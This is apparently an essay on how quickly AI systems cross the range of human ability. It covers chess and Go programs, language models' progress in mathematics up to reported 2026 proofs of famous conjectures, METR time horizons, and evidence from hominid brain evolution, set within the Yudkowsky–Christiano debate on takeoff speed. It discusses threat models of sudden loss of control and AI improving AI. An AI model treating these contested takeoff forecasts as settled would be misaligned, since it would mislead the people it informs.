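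Grace nevertheless thought the record was relevant to general AI. If a general system is a bundle of narrow skills, and each skill crosses its own human range slowly and at a different time, the system's overall performance should not jump. This argument is sound if the skills are separate, but weaker if a single method improves many of them at once. Two years later, DeepMind produced a method that did this for three games.

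### Hours on the training clock

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that it began with random moves and, after three days of playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

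AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the final result. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The program plays against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its prediction towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games for the network to learn from.

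AlphaZero needed under two hours of training to surpass the champion shogi program Elmo, four hours to surpass the chess program Stockfish, and eight hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have crossed the human range in chess in less than four hours, while chess programs as a group had taken 49 years.

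The time machines took to cross the human range in board games is longer than AlphaZero's four hours of training mainly because those four hours exclude the decades of research on neural networks and search, and the design of the chips AlphaZero ran on.

Training time also depends on how many computers work at once. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in four hours. The full nine-hour run produced 44 million games of chess, which implies about 19 million by the time AlphaZero passed Stockfish. Someone who played ten games a day would need about five thousand years to play that many.

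The argument that society will see superhuman AI coming depends on a long crossing time, measured as Grace measures it, by how long people can watch machines perform within the human range. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky instead used training time and drew attention to the "sheer speed of capability gain". But a short training time produces a surprise only if no earlier system has already spent years in the human range. AlphaGo Zero arrived a year and a half after Lee's defeat, and AlphaZero more than a decade after chess programs had passed every human, so the public already knew that machines could beat people at both games.

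A quick training run could surprise people if it used a new method on a task where all earlier machines had failed. Its developers still need not be surprised. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero's strength throughout training, so they could have stopped it at any level they liked. People outside the laboratory would not see such measurements, so a four-hour crossing would be effectively instantaneous to them.

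Short training times also weaken Grace's argument about bundles of skills. AlphaZero learned three games with the same algorithm and almost the same settings, though a separate copy was trained for each. If a general method can learn a new task in hours, machines could cross many human ranges they have not yet entered soon after the method arrives. The long crossing times of earlier, specialised programs would then be a poor guide to future ones. AI Impacts similarly concedes that if recursive self-improvement begins and machines start to do the research, the past pace of human researchers is less informative.

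AlphaGo Zero's training was a modest kind of self-improvement, because as the program played better, the games it learned from also got better. The gains did not keep accelerating. The program passed 3,739 Elo points within three days and reached 5,185 after forty, so the last 37 days added less than 1,450. But training improved only its play and left its learning algorithm unchanged, whereas a seed AI could rewrite that too.

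### What more computing power brought

Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power behind them. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Constant gains in rating therefore required exponential growth in computing power. One reason is that the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move a program looks ahead. If each player has ten choices per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 lines of play, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million.

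The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses these results to argue that returns diminish. He writes that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. He found similar patterns in Thompson and colleagues' data on weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its explosive growth would need even more explosive growth in computing. Thorstad invites anyone who disagrees to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially.

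In chess and Go, steady growth in Elo rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is a logarithm of odds. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average. That multiplies the odds by 10^(37.6/400), or about 1.24, each year, so the odds doubled roughly every three years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, which raised their odds by about 62 per cent a year. Thorstad could object that the odds of winning at chess are not intelligence, but the same is true of the chess ratings his argument starts from.

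Some of his other measures could not have passed his test because they have a maximum. The protein-folding score cannot exceed 100, and neither can the percentage of wells in which an oil company finds oil. Growth in these measures has to level off, even if the programs behind them keep improving quickly.

Part of Thorstad's case still holds when gains are measured in odds rather than rating points. Ten times the computing brought a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds by only about four. A hundred times the computing would multiply them by about sixteen. Returns to computing in chess were therefore less than proportional even on the measure most favorable to them, though far better than "linear gains from exponential growth" suggests.

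Steady gains in rating produce exponential growth in the odds of winning but sharply diminishing growth in the number of games won. A player who gains 400 points on a previously equal opponent raises their expected score from 50 in 100 games to about 91. The next 400 points raise it to 99, and the 400 after that to 99.9. Further improvement therefore soon adds almost nothing against a single fixed rival, although a player whose rivals are also improving may need every point to keep up.

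The figure of 242 points probably overstates the effect of computing. Programmers were improving their methods during the same decades, and comparing ratings with computing power alone can attribute some of those gains to hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran old and new versions of Stockfish against each other and found that better hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in rating and better algorithms the rest. Grace's 2015 figure for hardware alone was 30 to 60 points per doubling, or 100 to 200 points for ten times the computing, which multiplies the odds by 1.8 to 3.2.

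Grace also considered whether a machine built more like a brain might gain more from extra hardware, but left the question open. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and from that correlation she made what she called a very rough estimate that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 rating points at chess. At that rate, a system could cross the 2,000-point human range in about seven doublings, while one that gained 30 to 60 points per doubling would need between 33 and 67. But a doubling of brain size is far outside the variation among living people, and the correlation may not hold that far.

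## Language models from school arithmetic to famous conjectures

Programs that play chess or Go are poor stand-ins for the AI that Yudkowsky was forecasting, because each can do only one thing. A language model, a neural network trained first to predict text, can attempt almost any task described in words. Mathematics is a good place to follow its progress because few people would dispute which levels are harder. School word problems are easier than Olympiad problems, and hardly anyone ever proves an important theorem.

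### From word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2021 OpenAI tested its best system on primary-school word problems, which take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The system got 55 per cent right, and a small group of children aged nine to twelve got 60 per cent. But the largest models scored below 7 per cent on MATH, a collection of competition problems from the same year. A graduate student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40 per cent on it, and a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. Google's model Minerva reached 50 per cent on MATH in June 2022.

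The Olympiad sets six problems for the best school pupils of each country. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's programs solved four of them, finishing one point short of a gold medal. They worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and took three days on one problem. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit and with proofs written in ordinary language. *Nature* published DeepMind's account of its 2024 silver-medal performance in November 2025, according to a timeline from Lean.

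Machines had begun to contribute to research before they won gold. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 research problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. A year later, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), an AI agent that proposed proofs and checked them in Lean solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

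The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. It states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a trivial set, all lie on one line. If this is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most √x · ln(x)/(8π), except when x is small. For primes below a trillion, the error would be at most 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion.

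In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes its progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution than a week earlier. This was a reasonable view, since the share of zeros covered does not measure progress towards a full proof. The full proof came just over three months later.

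Other famous problems were solved in the meantime. In September an internal OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The problem is only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mathematicians had sometimes made fluids behave abnormally by applying irregular forces, but the prize problem concerns smooth forces, as Quanta Magazine explains.

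In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can even slightly beat the standard approximations, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. An AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that month. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that excludes zeros from part of the region where they might lie. Human experts had already worked through this proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

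On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Volunteers compiled the code, compared the theorem it proves with the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

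Alpöge did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes how he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. The Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X long, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

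Other results needed far less guidance. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of work in *Quanta Magazine* with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

### Five years, or two

The Riemann proof is a reasonable place to end the crossing because the best number theorists had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. A new result alone would not be enough, since AlphaEvolve produced 23 in 2025 that a specialist might have matched. If Alpöge's guidance is thought to disqualify the Riemann proof, ending instead at the invariant subspace problem, which was resolved twelve days later, or at the October results would change the total time by less than two months.

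The starting point makes more difference. The earliest sensible one is October 2021, when a machine nearly matched children at word problems. Another is when Minerva outscored the reluctant graduate student, though that student was well above the bottom of the human range. Yudkowsky later suggested that machines reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

| Starting point | Time to the Riemann proof | Compared with one month | Share of chess's 49 years |
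|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, October 2021 | 5 years 1 month | 61 times as long | 10% |
| Minerva, June 2022 | 4 years 5 months | 53 times as long | 9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 years 6 months | 30 times as long | 5% |
| o1, December 2024 | 1 year 11 months | 23 times as long | 4% |

The month in the third column is the time Yudkowsky's arrow took to get from below the village idiot to above Einstein. No starting point gives a crossing of hours, weeks or decades. A two-year crossing is 24 times as long as a month and about a twenty-fourth as long as the one in chess, so it is almost exactly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

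Scott Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as clever as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Nobody is building such a ring, but the proof now exists. It came after years in which the public could watch language models do homework.

Yet the proof surprised nearly everyone. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035 the week before the proof, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Five years of steady improvement had not led people to expect that the most famous problem in mathematics was weeks from being solved, even though a wide human range is supposed to give them time to see superhuman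 machines coming.

Steady improvement can produce this kind of surprise when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will succeed in 0.6 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step it will succeed in 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent in 90 per cent. The real effect is smaller, because mathematicians and models can go back and repair mistakes. But someone who looked only at finished proofs would still see almost none for a long time and then suddenly many.

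### Longer tasks and paid work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks a broader measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long human experts take to complete tasks. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's tasks are mainly in software.

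The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, about 32 times as long, or five doublings in twenty months. METR had earlier found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have been about six hours in November 2026 and reached 27 hours in early 2028. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling every 3.6 months.

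These figures are rough because METR has added longer and harder tasks since its first measurements, and because nobody knows exactly how long each task takes people. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the best models' horizons by around 30 per cent, and could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent. A 60 per cent cut would reduce the November figure from 27 hours to about 11. At the current pace, models would make up that difference in under five months, so the uncertainty matters little to the trend.

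Time horizons are less helpful for measuring the human range. They compare tasks by length, and a 27-hour task does not necessarily require a cleverer person than a one-hour task, only one who can keep track of the work for longer. The scale therefore has no obvious place for the village idiot or Einstein. It shows how quickly machines are improving at work that skilled people can already do.

The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to ordinary employment. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

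Successes rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while failures fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. An employer who could use an agent only if it nearly always succeeded would have noticed little change, but one who could cheaply check each result and redo the bad ones would have gone from getting almost no useful work to getting a great deal. A typical freelancer would not score 100 per cent either, because the projects come from many trades, and an architect who also had to edit videos and compose music would probably fail at most of them. A model that scores 41.3 per cent may already do better across the whole set than any one person could, although it is still less reliable in each trade than that trade's professionals.

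### Many crossings

Even in mathematics, machines did not reach the levels of ability in the order people do. AlphaEvolve was improving on research results two months before any model won Olympiad gold. Outside mathematics the differences are larger. METR also set tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

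Much of this unevenness comes from training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Mathematics is therefore one of the subjects where models are most likely to cross the human range quickly, and five years is probably closer to the fastest crossing times than to typical ones.

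Machines cross the human range at different times on different tasks, so any single figure for the crossing time depends on how one combines the tasks. Suppose machines enter the human range at one task in 2000 and leave it in 2010, then enter the range at another in 2020 and leave it in 2025. Neither crossing takes more than ten years, but 25 years pass between the first entry and the last exit. In reality, the first program to play a complete game of chess appeared in 1957, and machines have still not passed people at designing useful tests of AI. Measured from first entry to last exit, the crossing has lasted almost seventy years and is unfinished, even though crossings on individual tasks have become much shorter.

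Grace's argument about bundles of skills still partly holds for language models. They get better at many skills at once, but the skills have not improved closely enough together to produce a single jump.

The forecast of a sudden loss of control requires machines to leave the human range only at the tasks that bring power, not at every task. Proving theorems is probably not high on that list, but Yudkowsky, reacting to the Riemann proof in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The proof doesn't establish how far the methods carry over, and METR's judgment tasks suggest that a good deal falls outside what people can definitely test. He was right, though, that the proof answers one earlier doubt. Until November, a sceptic could say that AI was solving only the famous problems that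 happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the drawing that places the village idiot very close to Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that the gap had accounted for less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that he had won a bet on the subject.

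Seven per cent of 75 years is five years and three months. Nobody could check the figure properly when he gave it, because no machine had yet passed the best people at mathematics or any other science. It has held up in mathematics, where the 61 months from word problems to the Riemann hypothesis are 6.8 per cent of 75 years, and the 30 months from GPT-4o are 3.3 per cent.

Measuring the gap in years favours the claim that the human range is narrow, however, because AI research has grown so much. If the amount of work going into AI doubles every five years, half of all the work so far was done in the last five. If it doubles every year, 97 per cent was. So a gap that took 7 per cent of the time may have taken most of the work, which is what Yudkowsky originally wanted the drawing to measure.

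One of his readers suggested another test, which uses only language models. Suppose that GPT-2, released in February 2019, was the chimp and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had reached the village idiot. The first stretch then took 49 months, and the second took 44 if it ended with the Riemann proof. With GPT-4o as the village idiot the stretches are 63 and 30 months, and with o1 they are 70 and 23. The test is loose, because GPT-2 resembled a chimp in very few ways. But even with the two later models, whose dates Yudkowsky prefers, the second stretch is between a third and a half of the first, while in his drawing it was a tiny fraction.

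The bet goes back to a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level at the Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

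It was a real but small success. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards have trusted Yudkowsky by about two to one. Both had thought the event unlikely. The bet also tested the speed of progress more than the width of the human range, because a person who thought the range wide and progress very fast would have taken Yudkowsky's side too. One participant in a later discussion, after rereading part of the debate, thought Christiano looked slightly better overall because he had predicted a smoother rise in coding ability, and large revenues and investment before general AI.

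### What the critics and defenders made of it

That discussion began on the forum LessWrong, where Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the concession. He had long regarded the drawing as the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his circle had been badly wrong about AI. He asked how the admission changed Yudkowsky's other views. Adam Scholl, puzzled, replied that he had understood the drawing to mean that familiar differences between minds reveal little about how much intelligence is possible, and that he saw no recent evidence against this. Shlegeris agreed and withdrew his criticism. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he didn't need to withdraw it, because Yudkowsky had indeed been wrong about how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein.

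The concession is only about how long AI takes to cross the human range, so the claim that there is a great deal of room above Einstein survives it. The results of 2026 support that claim a little, at least in mathematics. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is more than one person could write or check in a lifetime. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the second draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Alpöge expects that others will soon simplify the argument enormously, so the proof may be long more because it is a first attempt than because human minds are limited.

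Another participant thought it was too early to call the drawing a mistake. They argued that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two of them had won Olympiad gold. If models reached Einstein's level within a couple of years, the drawing would have aged very well. For mathematics this was an excellent forecast. Others replied that a few years was still far longer than anyone had been talking about. One who had worked at MIRI remembered the claim as being that only days, weeks or months would separate an AI that could do almost no intellectual work from one that could overpower humanity. Both sides seem right, because two years is very little time for a legislature but still far too long for the scenario in which nobody has time to react.

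Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, attributed the slowness to how developers train language models. The models quickly reached a roughly human level because they learned to imitate human text, and the internet has vast amounts of text by ordinary people. They then improved much more slowly because text by geniuses is scarce. On this view, the drawing could still be right about an AI trained by a single method from nothing to far above human level.

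Ruthenis's explanation implies that models should struggle wherever good examples run out. Mathematics should have been one such area, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to imitate, yet models went from Olympiad gold to that proof in sixteen months. He had thought reinforcement learning a less efficient and less general substitute for imitation, but it seems to have been good enough in mathematics. His account fits much better on tasks where a computer cannot check the answers, such as METR's tasks on judgment.

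Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, denied that there had been any crawl. He argued that measures such as the time horizon had risen smoothly and had not slowed after the period when developers relied mostly on ever larger amounts of text. He thought that performance grew roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase in computing brings the same improvement. The next year's results supported him against Ruthenis, and if anything he was too cautious, because the time horizon began to double about twice as fast. On his account, the time taken to cross the human range also depends on how much money developers spend. A company that multiplies its computing by ten every year would cross the range twice as fast as one that takes two years to do so, and this difference would have nothing to do with how alike human brains are.

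Another defender of the drawing separated intelligence from knowledge. A system of modest intelligence can compensate by knowing an enormous amount, including many ways to solve problems, but knowledge raises performance more slowly than intelligence would. On this theory, language models have been crossing the human range slowly, by gaining knowledge, and a small change in a brain may still separate a dull person from a genius. The defender's evidence is that a person improves much more than a program does from a thousand games of chess or Go.

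A critic answered that developers had hardly tried to make game programs learn from few examples, since a program can easily play many games against itself. The critic estimated that typical game-playing networks are about a hundredth the size of language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks need less data to learn the same thing. This is a fair reply to the comparison with games, though it leaves open whether a larger network would match a person.

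The proofs of 2026 give evidence both for and against this theory. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A model that has read all of it has an advantage that no human specialist can match. But Alpöge was most impressed by new ideas, which Claude could not have looked up. The solution to the invariant subspace problem is even harder to explain by knowledge alone, because it is only five pages long and experts had worked on the problem for decades with the same literature.

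## Apes, early humans and the growth of the brain

How much machines would gain by crossing the human range is a separate question from how quickly they would cross it. The original evidence that they would gain a lot comes from human prehistory. Over several million years, the hominids, the line that led to modern humans, evolved brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans now have nuclear weapons and have landed on the Moon, so a modest change in the brain seems to have brought an enormous increase in power.

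Yudkowsky did not trust this simple reading. Most of the difference between the two brains probably lies in their algorithms, meaning how the neurons are wired and what they compute. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlargement alone could turn an early hominid into a human, the change should not have taken millions of years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he therefore looked for a way to use the growth of the brain to learn about returns without assuming that size was the main cause. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, he offered the result as a sample of its ideas that would be new to readers.

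### Cheaper thinking and cheaper light

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or the immune system. If a little extra energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains would leave more descendants. Brains would then shrink until a little extra energy was equally useful in either place.

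Now suppose a mutation improves the wiring, so that the same thinking takes only 19 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and do the same work using less energy. If extra thinking is worth a lot, the brain may grow, because each unit of brain now does more. Hominids' wiring improved and their brains grew, so Yudkowsky concluded that the improvements had raised the marginal return on brain (the benefit of adding a little more), and that thinking did not have sharply diminishing returns.

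Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. Suppose a household spends £10 a month on light, and new bulbs halve the price. If its rooms are already as bright as anyone wants, it buys the same light for £5. If it would also like to light the garden and the shed, it may buy three times as much and spend £15. Someone who saw only the bills could infer from the increase that the household still had good uses for more light.

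In a simple model, whether more efficient wiring leads to a larger brain depends on how the benefit of thinking grows with the amount of thinking. Let B be the size of the brain, a the efficiency of its wiring, and c the fitness lost per unit of brain. The amount of thinking is aB, and selection favours the brain size that maximises the benefit of thinking minus cB. If the benefit is the logarithm of aB, the best size is 1/c, so better wiring does not change the size of the brain. If the benefit is 2√(aB), the best size is a/c², so wiring four times as efficient produces a brain four times as large.

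But the square root in the second version also gives diminishing returns, since hominids end up with sixteen times the thinking and only four times the benefit. On these assumptions, the growth of the brain rules out returns as weak as a logarithm, but it does not show that returns were proportional, let alone steep. The best brain size also rises when c falls. If meat and cooking had cut c to a quarter by making energy easier to get, brains would have grown fourfold even with logarithmic returns and no better wiring.

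Yudkowsky presented an early form of the argument in 2008, in an imaginary dialogue called *Surprised by Brains*. A believer in the future of brains points out that they have been getting steadily larger, and a sceptic attributes this to sexual selection. Yudkowsky takes the objection seriously in his 2013 paper. If everyone competes to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring many more descendants, but an AI working on a problem in biology gets no such advantage from being slightly better.

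### What the fossils leave open

A second argument came from the pace of evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky admits that these are only three named points in a continuous record, and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger, so improvements could have become harder without taking longer.

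He answers with a calculation from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to about 77,000 generations, or 1.9 million years at 25 years per generation. If successive improvements to the brain had brought rapidly shrinking advantages, its evolution would have almost stopped. This limits how fast the returns to intelligence can have fallen, but only when those returns are measured in descendants.

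Yudkowsky also thought that if returns to intelligence diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as none of the millions of poisonous species has far better poison than all the rest. But humans did have close competitors in the Neanderthals, who may have had larger brains than modern humans and disappeared only about 40,000 years ago. A species with a small lead could have displaced or absorbed its rivals, so the lack of a rival today is weak evidence of how large the human lead was.

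He concedes that the argument is almost entirely unquantified. It shows that better wiring made larger brains worth having, but not how much more thinking a larger brain does. He can say that human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against the view that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Differences among living people add little evidence. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could affect both. Since some people already have brains 25 per cent larger than average, an enlargement of that size cannot by itself produce superintelligence.

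Brains also did not keep growing in recent prehistory. The need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal may have limited their size, but Yudkowsky doubted that this limit constrained humans much, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. So either larger brains had stopped improving thinking much, or better thinking had stopped leading to many more descendants. The second possibility would not be a reason to worry less about AI, because intelligence can be powerful without leading to more children, as with John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses to mark the top of the human range, who had only one child.

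The difference between ability and reproductive success weakens the argument in the other direction too. Hominid brains may have grown because intelligence helped individuals win mates and allies, and that growth would then be weak evidence of what more intelligence would do for science or weapons.

### How much of the credit belongs to culture

Most of what a chimpanzee discovers is lost when it dies, whereas a person starts from what thousands of earlier people worked out. Hanson and others therefore credit shared culture with much of human power. There are also far more humans than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky accepts that if we attribute part of the Moon landing to population size and writing, we cannot also attribute that part to the individual brain.

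A made-up example shows how a small difference between brains could have such a large effect in this way. Suppose each generation of a species discovers ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on nothing, it never knows more than ten. If it passes on 90 per cent, its stock levels off at 100 techniques; if it passes on 99 per cent, at 1,000. Returns to better copying are therefore very steep, whereas doubling inventiveness only doubles the stock. Once copying is perfect, the stock has no ceiling, but it grows by only ten techniques a generation, and copying cannot improve further.

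Yudkowsky described this objection at length and then answered it. He argued that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so culture needs a brain able to absorb it. He was willing to believe that hominids crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but much less willing to believe that so young a species was already 99 per cent of the way over it rather than 10 per cent or less. People still spend years at school learning skills that AIs could copy from one another. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is odd if the first step delivered nearly all the benefit.

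An experiment with toddlers and apes gives some support to the cultural account. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or following their gaze.

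On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. The larger brain gave the children no overall advantage over the chimpanzees on physical problems, but a large advantage in learning from others and communicating with them.

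The comparison was not entirely fair, because humans ran the social tests, so only the children were tested by their own species. Toddlers are also far less capable than adults, who can solve physical problems far beyond any ape. The experiment does not show how much of that later advantage comes from teaching and how much from continued brain development. But it makes it harder to treat the difference between humans and apes as simply more general intelligence.

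Even if culture explains the jump, a machine might still make a similar one. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Genes do not record what an animal learns in its lifetime, so for most of prehistory nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Culture let hominids keep it, and their abilities grew far faster than evolution could have improved their brains. AI training has no such loss, because it changes the model directly and developers keep the result. Pope seems right about language models, which start with an enormous written record of human culture. Many copies of an AI could still make a smaller gain of the same kind if they began to pool what each had learned at work.

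Hanson also asked who would benefit from an advance. Hominids could not pass a useful gene to chimpanzees, so they kept their whole lead. Farming and industry gave the groups that started them much smaller leads. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking out more easily. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson thought an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

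Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, so the case is weaker evidence about a machine that can improve its own thinking. Yudkowsky added that better cognitive algorithms might spread among AIs but could not easily spread to human brains. In his view, people could fall behind machines as chimpanzees fell behind hominids, even if no single AI got far ahead of the others.

### What evolution was selecting for

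In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) disputed the inference from ape evolution to a sudden leap in AI ability. Evolution selects for fitness, and a chimpanzee's fitness depends little on inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Chimpanzees could therefore be hopeless at all of these even if a few simple changes would have made them much better. When hominids began to live by tools and shared knowledge, selection started to favour such changes, and ability rose quickly. AI developers reward useful work from the beginning, so Christiano saw no reason to expect AI to be nearly useless for a long time and then improve suddenly. He also argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something first, so an AI slightly less capable than the decisive one would precede it and would already transform the world.

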